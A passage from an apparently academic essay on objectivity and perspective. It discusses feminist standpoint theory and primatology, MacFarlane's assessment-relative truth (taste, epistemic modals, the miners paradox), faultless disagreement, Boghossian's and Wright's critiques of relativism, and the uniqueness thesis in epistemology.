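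Later researchers have also checked the old assumption that males dominate females. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, compiled data on contests between the sexes in 151 populations. Males won virtually all the contests in 25 populations, and females did in 20. In most populations, the remaining 106, either sex could win. Male dominance was most common in species that live on the ground and in which males are much larger than females. Hrdy notes that ground-living monkeys are the easiest to study, so the first observers' sample was probably skewed partly because they couldn't see well into the trees.

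Hrdy thinks it mattered a good deal that many of the new researchers were women, and points out that by 1984 women made up 36 percent of the American Society of Primatologists, well above their share of science in general. But being a woman was clearly not enough, since she says that the few women in the field in the 1960s, including Jane Goodall, had accepted the male-centred picture. She adds that several men did important work on the new one. Hrdy suspects that women researchers had come to see themselves differently, which fits the claim that people have to achieve a standpoint. This is one participant's account of one discipline, though, and research methods were also improving over the same years.

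Haraway stresses that the new accounts of females are also situated and open to challenge. Hrdy agrees that scientists should challenge them, but she rejects what some feminists called "conscious partiality", the proposal that researchers should choose the right bias, since nobody can avoid having one. She sees no advantage in specifying beforehand what a study may find. This is a fair warning to anyone who follows Harding in letting values direct research. Concern for the mothers led Hrdy to ask a new question about langurs, but she would have learned nothing if that concern had also determined her answer.

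### The bias paradox

Feminists who criticise the early baboon studies as biased also say that all knowledge is partial. If so, their own view is partial too, and it is hard to see what their criticism amounts to. The philosopher Louise Antony named this the bias paradox in 1993, as *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches* recounts. *The bias paradox* argues that without impartiality, at least as an ideal, there seem to be no principled criteria for judging between people with different perspectives. Kristina Rolin later found the same tension in standpoint theory, which holds both that all knowledge is situated and that some standpoints are superior. Engqvist (2020) replies in *Bias Paradox* that the theory does not contradict itself.

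Part of the paradox comes from the word "partial", which can mean either incomplete or distorted. Every map is incomplete, but a map that shows a nonexistent bridge is also distorted. The early account of baboons was incomplete because it left out most of what females did, and it also included the false claim that they had almost no influence on the group. Every observer's account is incomplete, but not every account is distorted in this way.

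Identifying the distortions still requires a standard. Kukla (2008) defines objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real", which means roughly that the facts can show a claim to be wrong. On this definition, a person can be objective without standing outside every perspective. Kukla adds that which standpoints give the best access to a subject is at least partly an empirical question, so a standpoint theorist cannot settle it by definition.

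An earlier paper, *Objectivity and perspective in empirical knowledge* (Kukla, 2006), challenges the common assumption that if one person has good grounds for a claim, any rational person exposed to the same things must have them too. The mechanic is a counterexample. She and the driver hear the same noise, but only she can tell from it that a wheel bearing is failing. Her grounds depend on her training, but whether the bearing is worn does not, and she can take off the wheel to check.

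Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, treats objectivity as a property of communities rather than individuals. She thinks a claim is justified by surviving criticism from people with different assumptions, in a community that takes criticism seriously. This explains why Harding and Hrdy both want a wider range of researchers. But a community can agree and still be wrong, as the primatologists were for two decades, so Longino's account seems to need something like Kukla's as well.

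Together, these replies deal with the paradox fairly well where people can agree on a test. Researchers who disagreed about how female baboons behave could all accept that following identified females for several years was a good way to find out. The replies work less well where the standard is itself in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hartsock holds that ways of knowing based on caring for everyone's needs produce more valuable representations than ways based on domination. Many people will agree because they already value meeting everyone's needs. Someone who doesn't share that value will not find out from a practical test that he is wrong.

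### Nagel and Haraway

Haraway attacks the "gaze from nowhere" only two years after Nagel published *The View from Nowhere*, but neither her essay nor its notes mention him. She was arguing with sociologists and other feminists, and against a picture of science she found in textbooks and magazines. She and Nagel both deny that anyone can have a complete view from nowhere, and both reject relativism. Readers who set them against each other because of the shared phrase tend to miss how much they agree.

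Nagel and Haraway differ over how a person should improve a limited view. Nagel relies on repeatedly stepping back from one's own view, much of which a person can do alone. Haraway thinks people should combine their located views, because others can question what any one person takes for granted.

The history of primatology suggests that each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Nobody can step back from an assumption she hasn't noticed. The early baboon watchers could have asked what females did when they were not in heat, but for years most of them didn't, and it took people with other interests to raise the question. Haraway, however, says little about how to tell whether joining several views has produced a better account or just a compromise. Nagel's method supplies a test, which is whether the new account explains why things looked as they did before. The later account of baboons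 passes this test, since it explains that the troop looked like a male hierarchy because males were easier to recognise and observers recorded females mainly when they were mating.

Hrdy applied the same test to herself. She ended her 1977 book on langurs by writing that the females had the means to control their own destinies but were caught in an evolutionary trap, and she later remarked that she might as well have written "we". Nagel would call this stepping back, since Hrdy had come to see that her sympathy shaped her view. Haraway would add that Hrdy noticed this only after she began reading feminist writers, and that her new view, though better, was still the view of someone in particular.

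## Truth that varies with the speaker or the judge

Nagel's physicists and Haraway's baboon watchers had different views of the same world, but the facts they sought did not change with the viewer. Some philosophers of language study a more radical dependence on perspective, in which the same remark can be true for one person and false for another. They have worked out exact rules for it, mostly since 2000. Their usual examples are about food, because few people think a disagreement over whether something tastes good has a hidden right answer.

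### Joe's sandwich

Joe loves vegemite, a salty yeast spread, and says that his vegemite sandwich is tasty. Sasha can't stand vegemite and says that the sandwich isn't tasty. John MacFarlane, a philosopher at Berkeley, uses this example in *Relativism* (2011) to compare theories of what Joe has claimed. He is a leading defender of the view that the truth of such a claim depends on who is judging it.

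An objectivist thinks the sandwich either is tasty or isn't, so Joe or Sasha must be wrong. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) objects that people don't talk as if they believed this. Someone who knows he is colour-blind becomes careful about calling things red, but Joe doesn't become careful about calling things tasty when he learns that many people hate vegemite. This is evidence about what people mean by "tasty", but it doesn't prove that nothing is tasty in itself.

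Contextualism is the view that the speaker's situation determines whether the claim is true. In its usual form, it treats "tasty" rather like "nearby", so Joe has in effect said that the sandwich is tasty to him. This explains why he needs no evidence beyond liking it. But then Sasha has in effect said that it isn't tasty to her, which doesn't contradict what Joe said, although both of them think it does.

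If Joe had said "vegemite is tasty *to me*", Sasha could have answered "I didn't realise that", but she can't answer "vegemite is tasty" that way while she finds it disgusting. In *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright*, MacFarlane adds that someone who hears "apples are tasty" and replies "That's false, but apples are tasty" seems to contradict herself. If "tasty" meant "tasty to me", her reply would make sense.

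Contextualists can explain some disagreement by saying that "tasty" refers to a standard that everyone in the conversation shares, or is trying to establish. Joe and Sasha would then contradict each other about that standard. But people also disagree across conversations. In one of MacFarlane's examples, an adult overhears some ten-year-olds calling knock-knock jokes funny and thinks they are wrong, although he isn't part of their conversation.

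### Two contexts and three theories

MacFarlane's own theory needs two contexts where most theories of meaning have one. The context of use is the situation in which someone makes a claim. The context of assessment is the situation in which someone judges it, who may be the same person years later. Call them c and c′. Let w(c) be the world in which the speaker makes the claim, t(c) the speaker's taste at the time, and t(c′) the assessor's taste. For a sentence S such as "this is tasty", the two rules are:

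Contextualism: S is true as used at c and assessed from c′ if and only if S is true at ⟨w(c), t(c)⟩.

Relativism about truth: S is true as used at c and assessed from c′ if and only if S is true at ⟨w(c), t(c′)⟩.

Both rules compare the sandwich as it actually is with somebody's taste. The contextualist always uses the speaker's taste, and the relativist uses the taste of whoever is assessing the claim. So under the relativist's rule, Joe's claim is true as assessed by Joe and false as assessed by Sasha, and there is no further fact about which of them is the right assessor.

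Nonindexical contextualism lies between the two. MacFarlane coined the name for a view that the philosopher Max Kölbel defended in a 2002 book. On this view, "the sandwich is tasty" has no hidden "to me", so Joe asserts exactly what Sasha denies. This claim is true relative to some tastes and false relative to others, but whether a speaker was correct to assert it depends only on that speaker's taste. Sasha therefore rejects what Joe said but has to grant that he was correct to say it.

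MacFarlane thinks this is too weak to count as full disagreement. Suppose you say at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and someone else denies it at three. On one common theory, you have accepted and the other person has rejected the same content, which is true at some times and false at others. But you don't disagree, because your claim was about two o'clock and the other person's was about three. MacFarlane wants the accuracy of one person's claim to rule out the accuracy of the other's. His rule ensures this, since no single assessor can count both Joe's claim and Sasha's as accurate.

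A person deciding whether to say something is her own assessor, so c and c′ are the same, and the two rules always give the same answer about whether she may say it. They give different results only when someone looks back at a claim from a new context. MacFarlane therefore adds a rule for retraction: you ought to withdraw an earlier claim if it isn't true as assessed from your present context. Withdrawing it needn't involve admitting that you did anything wrong.

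Suppose Joe later comes to hate vegemite, and everyone knows how he used to feel about it. The three theories then give these results.

| Theory | What Joe asserted | As judged by Joe at the time | As judged by Sasha | As judged by Joe after his taste changes | Must he then retract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | The sandwich is tasty to him | Correct | Correct | Correct | No |
| Nonindexical contextualism | The sandwich is tasty | Correct | Correct, though she rejects what he asserted | Correct, though he now rejects what he asserted | No |
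| Relativism about truth | The sandwich is tasty | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Yes |

MacFarlane says that at ten he called fish sticks tasty, and that they now disgust him. He thinks he can't coherently call what he said false and also stand by having said it. An objectivist would agree that he must take it back, so retraction doesn't favour relativism over every rival. MacFarlane needs two observations about how people talk. They call food tasty without worrying that others disagree, which counts against objectivism, and they take it back when their tastes change, which counts against both kinds of contextualism. The second observation is much less obvious, and MacFarlane admits it is hard to test. Someone who says "forget what I said" may just mean that the remark is no longer useful.

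### What might be true

The same rules work when the parameter is a body of information instead of a taste. Maria says of a different Joe, "Joe might be in Boston." George, who has just seen him down the hall, tells her she is wrong, and she takes it back. If she was talking only about what her own information left open, her claim was true and she had nothing to take back. If she was talking about everyone's information, including George's, she had no right to make the claim, because she didn't know what George knew. On MacFarlane's account, whether the claim is true depends on the information of the person assessing it, so Maria was entitled to make it when she did and ought to withdraw it once she knows more.

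The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested a simpler explanation, that George's "no" denies only that Joe *is* away, not that he might be. MacFarlane replies with a case in which Sally says that Joe is probably in China and George answers, "No, he is just as likely to be in Japan." George isn't denying that Joe is in China, so he must be denying that Joe is probably there.

Joe's actual location is the same for everybody in these examples, but the truth of a claim about what is possible or probable varies. MacFarlane treats several other kinds of claim in a similar way, including claims about the future and about knowledge. If nothing yet settles whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, he counts "there will be a sea battle" as inaccurate when assessed today but accurate when assessed tomorrow with the battle under way. He has also developed the most sophisticated version of the view about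 knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*. For example, someone may say over breakfast that she knows where her car is, and then, in a seminar on scepticism, deny that she knew it even at breakfast.

### Ten miners

The word "ought" gives the clearest example of dependence on information. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) uses a case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

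| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The person in charge doesn't know which shaft the miners are in. If she thinks the two shafts are equally likely, blocking A saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking a shaft would save more on average only if she were more than 90 percent sure the miners were in it. She sensibly concludes, "I ought to block neither." An adviser who knows that the miners are in A then tells her, "No, you ought to block A." He seems to be right too, and they seem to be answering the same question.

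Perhaps what she ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. In that case she was wrong to think she ought to block neither, and she could have known it, because she was certain from the start that blocking neither was not the best option given all the facts. An "ought" of that kind is useless for making decisions. For example, if no car is coming, speeding through a blind junction may be best given all the facts, but a driver who merely thinks the road is probably clear ought to slow down.

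Perhaps what she ought to do depends on what she knows. Then the adviser is wrong to say that she ought to block A, since she has already worked out what is best given her own evidence. One reply is that his advice becomes true by changing her evidence. But if she has reason to distrust him and learns nothing from what he says, he still reasonably believes that she ought to block A.

Many philosophers say instead that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective sense. This allows both speakers to be right, but it makes the adviser's "no" a mistake, because he is using "ought" in a different sense and so isn't contradicting her. Two senses are also too few. In another version of the story, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but he understands the water. He can see that blocking A will lose exactly one miner, while either of the other choices will save all ten or drown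 all ten, depending on where they are. He says she ought to block A. That is best given his evidence, but not given all the facts, since one of the other two choices would save everyone, and not given her evidence, which still favours blocking neither. Making him right would take a third sense of "ought", and further cases would require more.

A contextualist can avoid giving "ought" several senses by letting it refer to whatever evidence is relevant in the conversation, such as everything the rescue team collectively knows. But good advice could come from anyone. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happen to hear noises from shaft A. If the relevant evidence includes that of every possible adviser, the person in charge no longer has any idea what it favours, so she can't conclude that she ought to block neither shaft.

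The relativist ranks the options by the information of whoever is assessing the claim. "I ought to block neither" is therefore true as assessed by the person in charge and false as assessed by the adviser. Once she learns what he knows, it is false as assessed by her too, and she should withdraw it, although she was right to say it earlier.

The case also produces a paradox. It seems true that if the miners are in A she ought to block A, that if they are in B she ought to block B, and that they are in one or the other. It seems to follow that she ought to block one of the shafts, which she ought not to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane propose that "if" temporarily adds a supposition to the information used to rank the options. Blocking A is best given the information that the miners are in A, but she doesn't have that information, so it can be false that she ought to block A even when the miners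 are there. Kolodny and MacFarlane therefore have to deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid, though they argue that most everyday uses of it are unaffected.

Not everyone thinks such an elaborate theory is necessary. A contextualist may say that in answering "no", the adviser rejects the agent's plan and not her statement. Kiesewetter, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, grants that it can be useful to say what someone ought to do relative to particular evidence, but believes there is still a substantial question about whether what someone ought to do depends on the facts or on the agent's perspective. The case also differs from Joe's sandwich. The adviser knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and more, so once they pool their information there is no doubt about whose answer the agent should act on, whereas Joe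 and Sasha can pool everything they know about vegemite and still disagree.

### Disagreement without a mistake

The best-known argument for relativism about truth starts from the idea of faultless disagreement. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines this as a case in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He asks whether you and I could disagree in this way about whether Picasso was a better artist than Matisse. If such disagreements exist, an objectivist can't explain why neither person is mistaken, and a contextualist who adds a hidden "to me" to each claim can't explain why they disagree. Relativists claim to explain both the disagreement and the absence of a mistake.

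In *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity*, Ferrari (2016) sets out a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless. Assume that Anna judges a piece of sushi delicious, Marco judges that it isn't, and neither has made a mistake. If the sushi is delicious, Marco has judged falsely, which is a mistake and contradicts the assumption. So the sushi isn't delicious. But then Anna has judged falsely, which also contradicts the assumption.

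The argument depends on the principle that anyone who judges falsely has made a mistake. A relativist holds instead that people make a mistake only if their judgment is false relative to their own perspective. Even if the sushi is delicious by Anna's taste, Marco need not be mistaken by his. So the relativist can describe a faultless disagreement without contradiction. Yet according to Wright, a philosopher who once tried to rescue the idea of faultless disagreement by revising classical logic, most theorists have come to reject it as incoherent.

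The usual complaint is that if both people are right, they aren't really disagreeing. MacFarlane replies that "right" can mean either following the rules for making and taking back claims or saying something true, and that both people are right only in the first sense. Sasha can accept that Joe followed the rules when he made his claim, since the sandwich was tasty by his taste, and that he has no duty to take the claim back now. She can still say that what he claimed is false.

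The philosopher Mark Richard doubts that anyone taking part in a dispute can separate having a false belief from being mistaken. If I think Beaufort is a better cheese than Tome, I also think it is true that Beaufort is better. If you believe the opposite, I have to conclude that your belief is false, and therefore that you are mistaken. Boghossian has pressed a similar argument. Ferrari replies that such arguments don't prove that anybody is at fault as seen from outside the dispute. But they do threaten what Wright calls parity, the thought that your opinion is just as good as mine. People often think this about food while keeping their own opinion.

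Ferrari asks what Anna should think of Marco's taste. She can hardly regard his verdict as equally good if she thinks his taste is inferior to hers, and if she thinks it is equally good, it is unclear why she should be so committed to her own. He admits that this objection isn't conclusive. With sushi, the second option seems easy to accept, because people often prefer their own taste without thinking it better. But when Anna then calls Marco's opinion false, she seems to be saying little more than that she doesn't share it.

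Disagreement also usually gives people a reason to reconsider. If two equally careful people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, each has a reason to check. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) argues that a faultless disagreement never gives either person such a reason, and so may not be disagreement at all. MacFarlane, in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* (2021), accepts that disagreements about taste are weaker than disagreements about the age of the Earth, and counts his theory's ability to distinguish them in its favour. This position is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from faultless disagreement, because a contextualist who can explain why people say "no" to each other about food may not have much left to explain.

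### What relativism adds

Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, challenges MacFarlane to say how people's use of words would show that the truth of their claims varies with the judge. Retraction alone can't show this, because people also retract claims for ordinary reasons. In Wright's example, a walker on a misty Scottish ridge sees a peak and says that it could be the summit. That evening he learns from the map that the summit isn't visible from where he stood, and he says he was wrong. He has learned that his evidence was misleading, which is a reason to withdraw almost any claim. Retraction would show relativism only if speakers withdrew a claim while holding that their grounds for it weren't misleading. Wright doubts that ordinary talk reveals this.

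He also sketches a rival theory, minimalism, which needs no relative truth. A minimalist describes when people may make a certain kind of claim and when they must withdraw it. If you like a pâté, you may say both "I like this pâté" and "this pâté is delicious". But you may have to withdraw "delicious" if you have just brushed your teeth, if nobody else likes the pâté, or if you find out how the farmer treats the geese. Wright asks what would be left to explain once someone had completed such a description and said what this way of talking is for.

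MacFarlane disputes some of the details, such as the idea that having unusual tastes obliges you to stop calling things delicious. His main answer is that "tasty" can occur in indefinitely many sentences, such as "everyone got something tasty", and a list of rules for simple remarks won't cover them all. His own system determines when people may assert or must retract each one. If a minimalist built a system with the same structure and results, he says, it would hardly matter whether its central notion was called "truth" or "foo".

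That is a good account of what the theory is useful for, but it makes relativism sound less dramatic. If the name doesn't matter, the theory compactly describes when people make claims and take them back. Mark Schroeder, another critic, worries that the theory is also too flexible, since the same machinery could describe a word whose application depended on how many garbage cans were near the assessor. MacFarlane replies in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman* (2016) that existing theories can also describe plenty of absurd words, and that he wants to describe how languages work, not to explain why they contain the words they do. Evidence for relativism in his sense is therefore evidence about speakers' habits, and he grants that little follows from it about the ultimate nature of reality.

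### Does relativism refute itself?

Plato brought this charge against Protagoras in the *Theaetetus*. It threatens only global relativism, and MacFarlane's relativism is local. He claims that the truth of *some* sentences varies with the assessor, and he can state his theory in sentences whose truth doesn't vary. Even a relativist about nearly everything may allow exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kölbel excludes claims such as "an object is identical to itself".

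A subtler version of the charge is that nobody who accepts relativism about a subject can rationally hold opinions on it. Moruzzi, in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, imagines that Ann likes a cappuccino, Mary finds it horrible, and a friend converts them both to relativism about taste. Ann now believes that "this cappuccino tastes good" is true by her taste and false by Mary's. She can still rationally believe it, as Moruzzi agrees, though doing so may seem arbitrary. The retraction rule requires her to withdraw the claim only if it is false by *her* taste, and nothing she has learned about Mary shows that.

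Moruzzi thinks their argument has a more serious problem. Each woman can now see that, unless one of them changes her taste, she can't answer the other's challenge in a way the other should accept, so the rational thing for both would be to stop discussing it. He also thinks that believing something involves being ready to defend it, so they should give up their opinions too. If he is right, disputes about taste make sense only among people who don't understand their own words, and relativists had criticised contextualists for saying much the same.

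MacFarlane replies first that people do change one another's tastes by talking, for instance by drawing attention to a flavour or suggesting a comparison. He also distinguishes disputing, which is an activity, from disagreeing, which is a state. He has stopped arguing with a neighbour about climate change, for example, but they still disagree. This second reply shows that Ann and Mary can stop arguing and keep their opinions, but not why they should have argued in the first place. To explain that, MacFarlane relies on the fact that people find controversy uncomfortable and benefit from sharing tastes. Moruzzi finds this unsatisfying because it offers a fact about human psychology when he had hoped for a reason, though it does seem to describe many arguments about food.

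### From taste to morals

MacFarlane's 2014 book on relative truth covers taste, the future, knowledge, "might", "ought" and "if", but he takes no stand on whether morality is relative. In his account of "ought", the information varies with the assessor, but the standard for ranking the options in light of that information is the same for everyone. In the miners example, the agent and the adviser both want to save as many miners as they can.

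A moral relativist could turn the standard into a parameter as well. If the speaker's standard fills it, the result is close to Gilbert Harman's view that "this is wrong" means roughly that it is wrong according to the moral system the speaker accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jussi Suikkanen's objection that, on such a view, a utilitarian and a Kantian would have nothing to argue about when they disagree over whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge to his death to save five other people. They already agree that pushing him is right by the utilitarian standard and wrong by the Kantian one, and the view leaves no further question about whether it is right.

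MacFarlane thinks a moral relativist would do better to let the assessor's standard determine whether a moral claim is true. The utilitarian and the Kantian then contradict each other, as they believe they do. This also helps answer Boghossian's objection that a slaveholder can accept "slavery is wrong relative to moral code M". On this view, "slavery is wrong" doesn't mention a code, and a slaveholder whose standards permit slavery has to reject it.

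He still doesn't argue for moral relativism, because his evidence about "tasty" doesn't carry over to morality. People call a food tasty when they like it, even if they know that others don't. They are less ready to treat their own approval as enough to make an action right, so objectivism about morals has a much stronger case than objectivism about taste. Moral relativism is also harder to accept. The slaveholder's critic could still say that he is wrong, but she would have to add that he breaks no rule in denying it and that no further fact makes her the better judge. Ann can say this about Mary and the cappuccino without giving up anything she cares about.

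Some moral relativists try to limit how much of morality can vary. David Wong accepts that there is more than one adequate moral framework but holds that the conditions for human flourishing constrain them all, so part of morality is the same in each. MacFarlane suggests a more indirect way to investigate whether moral truth is relative, starting with the word "tasty". It seems to mean "tastes good", and its dependence on a judge could come from "tastes", from "good" or from the two together. If it comes from "good", relativists may have an argument that extends to "good person" and "good action". He thinks philosophers have barely begun to investigate where the dependence comes from.

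## The case for one correct answer

Relativists about truth give up the simple idea that what a person asserts or believes is just true or false, and never true for one person and false for another. The philosophers Cappelen and Hawthorne defend this idea in a book attacking relativism, and *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* notes that abandoning it would take a very good reason. People who hold the idea can accept that the legality of recording a call varies from state to state. They think truth itself doesn't vary, and that such examples show how much a short sentence leaves unsaid.

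### Finishing the question

Boghossian compares "It is raining" with "Tom is taller than", which isn't true or false until someone completes it. On the view he treats as standard, a New Yorker who says "It is raining" claims that it is raining in New York at that moment, and someone under a clear sky in Chicago has no reason to deny it. Similarly, "Is it legal to record this call?" might become "Does California law let one party record a confidential call without the others' consent?", and the answer is no wherever the person asking lives. Whether two lamps flash at the same time also has the same answer for every observer once someone specifies the reference frame.

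The completion argument extends this to every case. If an answer varies, it must vary with some parameter. Anyone who knows what the parameter is can state its value in the question, and then nothing is left to make the answer vary. So a question that seems to have several true answers is several questions with the same wording, each with one answer.

David Lewis suggested in 1980 that the New Yorker and the Chicagoan could instead be talking about the same claim, which is true relative to one city and false relative to the other. Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, objects that the two speakers still wouldn't disagree in any significant sense. For the weather, at least, relative truth seems to add nothing to completion.

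Stating the parameter helps only someone who knows which value applies to her. A traveller who has slept through her stopover may not know whether she has landed in New York or California. She can look up both states' laws, answer both completed questions correctly, and still not know whether she may record her next call. Her problem is like that of the shopper who had to learn "*I* am making a mess". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that some words like "I" are essential. A defender of completion can fairly answer that none of this makes truth relative, because both legal answers are correct for everybody and the traveller only needs to find out where she is.

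The argument is weaker when people disagree about which parameter to use. Courts can differ over which state's law covers the reporter in Virginia who records someone in Maryland, even if they agree on what each law allows. She needs to know which law applies to her, and adding "under Virginia law" to the question doesn't settle that.

A higher court could at least make that choice, but no court can choose between Joe's taste and Sasha's, and completing their claims leaves them nothing to dispute. A defender of completion may reply that they never really disagreed. That reply is believable for a dispute about vegemite, but much less so for one between an abolitionist and a slaveholder.

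### When a property turns out to be a relation

Boghossian, who opposes relativism, also thinks that completion ruins moral claims. Physicists could replace "simultaneous" with "simultaneous relative to a frame" because the new relation explains much of what the old one was supposed to explain. Not every replacement does this. For example, people once said that the soul leaves the body at death. We could count this as true by reinterpreting it to mean that consciousness ends, but Boghossian thinks that would be absurd, because they meant that a non-physical substance departs.

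He finds the same fault in relativism about justification. Galileo would accept that his observations justify Copernicanism, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cardinal Bellarmine, who also counted Scripture as evidence about the heavens, would not. But Bellarmine could agree that Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism *according to Galileo's standards* and be no more inclined to believe that the Earth moves. Replacing the first claim with the second therefore changes the subject, as in the case of slavery and moral code M.

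A relativist about truth can keep the original claims and make only their truth relative. Boghossian answers with a dilemma. Suppose Dora is such a relativist and thinks health care ought to be universal, Norma denies it, and each reasons flawlessly from her own moral standards. Dora must decide whether Norma has made a mistake. If Norma has, the mistake must be in her standards, since her reasoning was flawless. But then Dora thinks one set of standards is the best, and truth by the best standards looks just like absolute truth. If Norma has made no mistake, her standards are as correct as Dora's, and Boghossian can't see what they still disagree about. He compares them to a person who says "It is morning" in the morning and another who says "It is afternoon" in the afternoon.

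MacFarlane responds that Norma has followed the rules for making claims but has still said something false. This gives Dora something to deny, but Boghossian can ask why Dora should try to change Norma's mind if she thinks Norma's standards are no worse than her own.

Boghossian accepts that table manners vary. Slurping noodles is polite in Tokyo and rude elsewhere. But telling a child that slurping is rude here gives the child a reason to stop only because we also accept a general rule that, in certain matters, people ought to behave as the community around them finds appropriate. That rule is not relative to anything, though it requires different behaviour in different places, much as Ana and Beth went to different concert halls because of the same principle about parents.

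Someone could propose that all of morality works like table manners, with one absolute principle that people should follow local custom. Boghossian grants that this is coherent, but he thinks it deprives relativists of their two best arguments, which are that it is hard to see how absolute moral facts could be part of the universe or how anyone could know about them. A person who accepts one absolute principle can't use those doubts to dismiss the others. She has to argue, on ordinary moral grounds, that people should follow local custom in everything. This is very implausible for the treatment of children or the sick, even though it is plausible for how people eat noodles.

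### Judging by a standard

Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, argues that Boghossian misdescribes his opponent. Boghossian's relativist has to treat "Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism" as shorthand for a claim about what her own standards imply. Wright says this confuses judging *by* a standard with judging *what the standard requires*. A chef who isn't Jewish can correctly judge that kosher rules forbid a cheeseburger and see nothing wrong with eating one. An observant Jew who refuses the cheeseburger is judging by the rules, because she accepts them. A relativist can say that people who call a belief justified are judging by their standards, and that their claim is true relative to those standards, without saying that the claim is about the standards.

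This answers the complaint that relativists change the subject. But Wright then argues that relative truth is no use to a relativist about morals or justification. He takes a standard to be a general claim, for example that the simpler of two theories deserves more trust if both fit the data. The relativist can't call this claim absolutely true, because particular judgments that follow from it and the facts would then be absolutely true too. If its truth is relative to a further standard, the same question arises about that standard. If its truth is relative to itself, then every standard is true relative to itself, so the relativist has to add that a standard counts only for people who accept it.

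The relativist must then explain how anyone comes to accept a standard. Suppose Ana is wondering for the first time whether to trust simpler theories, and her existing standards leave the matter open. A relativist wants to say that she is free to accept this standard or not. Accepting it means taking it as true, but Ana can't be taking it as true relative to her current standards, because it isn't true relative to them. She must be using some other notion of truth, perhaps a modest one on which calling a claim true does little more than endorse it. Wright argues that once relativists allow this notion for standards, it will also suffice for claims about Galileo, and relative truth is no longer needed. Boghossian also locates the central difficulty here, finding it very hard to see how anyone could take a non-absolutist attitude to the standards themselves.

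In his reply, Boghossian accepts nearly all of this but denies that Wright's version of relativism improves on his own. Relativists about truth base their case on how competent speakers use words. Before 1905 everyone used "simultaneous" as if it needed no frame of reference, so if relativism were a thesis about usage, relativism about simultaneity would have been false until Einstein published his theory. Boghossian thinks a moral relativist has to make a claim about the world, as Einstein did, and our moral language might fail to reflect it.

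The two philosophers therefore agree that the main issue is whether reason constrains anyone's choice of basic standards. Philosophers who doubt this can express their doubt without claiming that truth is relative. Non-cognitivists, for example, hold that moral judgments express attitudes and don't describe facts. Wright points out that their doubts never relied on relative truth, so refuting relativism doesn't answer them.

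People also still disagree about which view should be called "relativism". *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (Leiter, 2026) responds to an interview about a report on the state of the humanities that Boghossian co-wrote. Boghossian had explained that the report uses "relativism" for the very narrow view that epistemic values always depend on moral or pragmatic ones. Someone can think that justification depends on a person's epistemic standards without holding that view.

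### Arguing against reason

Nagel argues in *The Last Word* (1997) that some ways of thinking are valid for everyone, not only for the people who use them. Suppose an anthropologist says that logic is only a habit of her culture. To support this, she has to compare cases, draw conclusions and reject whatever contradicts them, all of which require logic. Nagel holds that nobody can challenge the objectivity of logic without using it, so any such challenge has to be judged by logic. A sceptic can, however, challenge tea-leaf reading without relying on it.

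He also makes the familiar argument that the claim that all beliefs are subjective, meaning that each is from some point of view, refutes itself. If its defenders reply that the claim is itself subjective, he says, it doesn't rule out any objective claim, so we have no reason to accept it. A. W. Moore, in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, sympathises with the book but thinks this step is confused. People who share a point of view can have reasons from within it to accept the claim, and the claim does rule out the opposite claim made from the same point of view.

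Moore mainly criticizes Nagel for repeatedly showing that we can't help holding certain beliefs, when he needs to show that they aren't from any point of view. A belief can be true without being objective in this sense. Moore's example is the belief that a certain gesture is insulting, which is true because of social practices that the believers maintain. Even if nobody could doubt the belief, it would still depend on those practices.

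Nagel could reply that he is defending whole ways of thinking, such as logic or moral reasoning, and not single beliefs. Moore answers that this makes the conclusion too weak, because even if no one can avoid moral reasoning of some kind, every particular kind might still be from a point of view. His main complaint is that Nagel never tests the argument on a subject such as humour or colour, where it ought to fail. Moore worries that without such a test, a bigot could use the same argument to declare his prejudices objective.

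Nagel's argument raises a problem for someone who offers reasons for thinking that reasons are worthless, but it does much less to show that a particular moral question has one correct answer.

### How Alice and Bob come to agree

Geologists with different evidence could reasonably disagree about the age of the Earth. Defenders of the uniqueness thesis say that only a difference in evidence can make such disagreement reasonable. Schoenfield, who rejects the thesis, defines it in *Permission to Believe* (2014) as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, a rational person with that evidence can take only one attitude to the proposition. The attitude may be belief, suspended judgment or an exact degree of confidence.

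One argument for uniqueness is that evidence can't point both ways, because whatever supports a proposition counts equally against its opposite. The philosopher Roger White also imagines two pills, one that would make you believe a proposition and one that would make you believe its opposite. If your evidence makes both beliefs rational, swallowing a pill at random seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, which is hard to accept.

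The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal, even if their evidence differs. Two people have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities before either receives any private information. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

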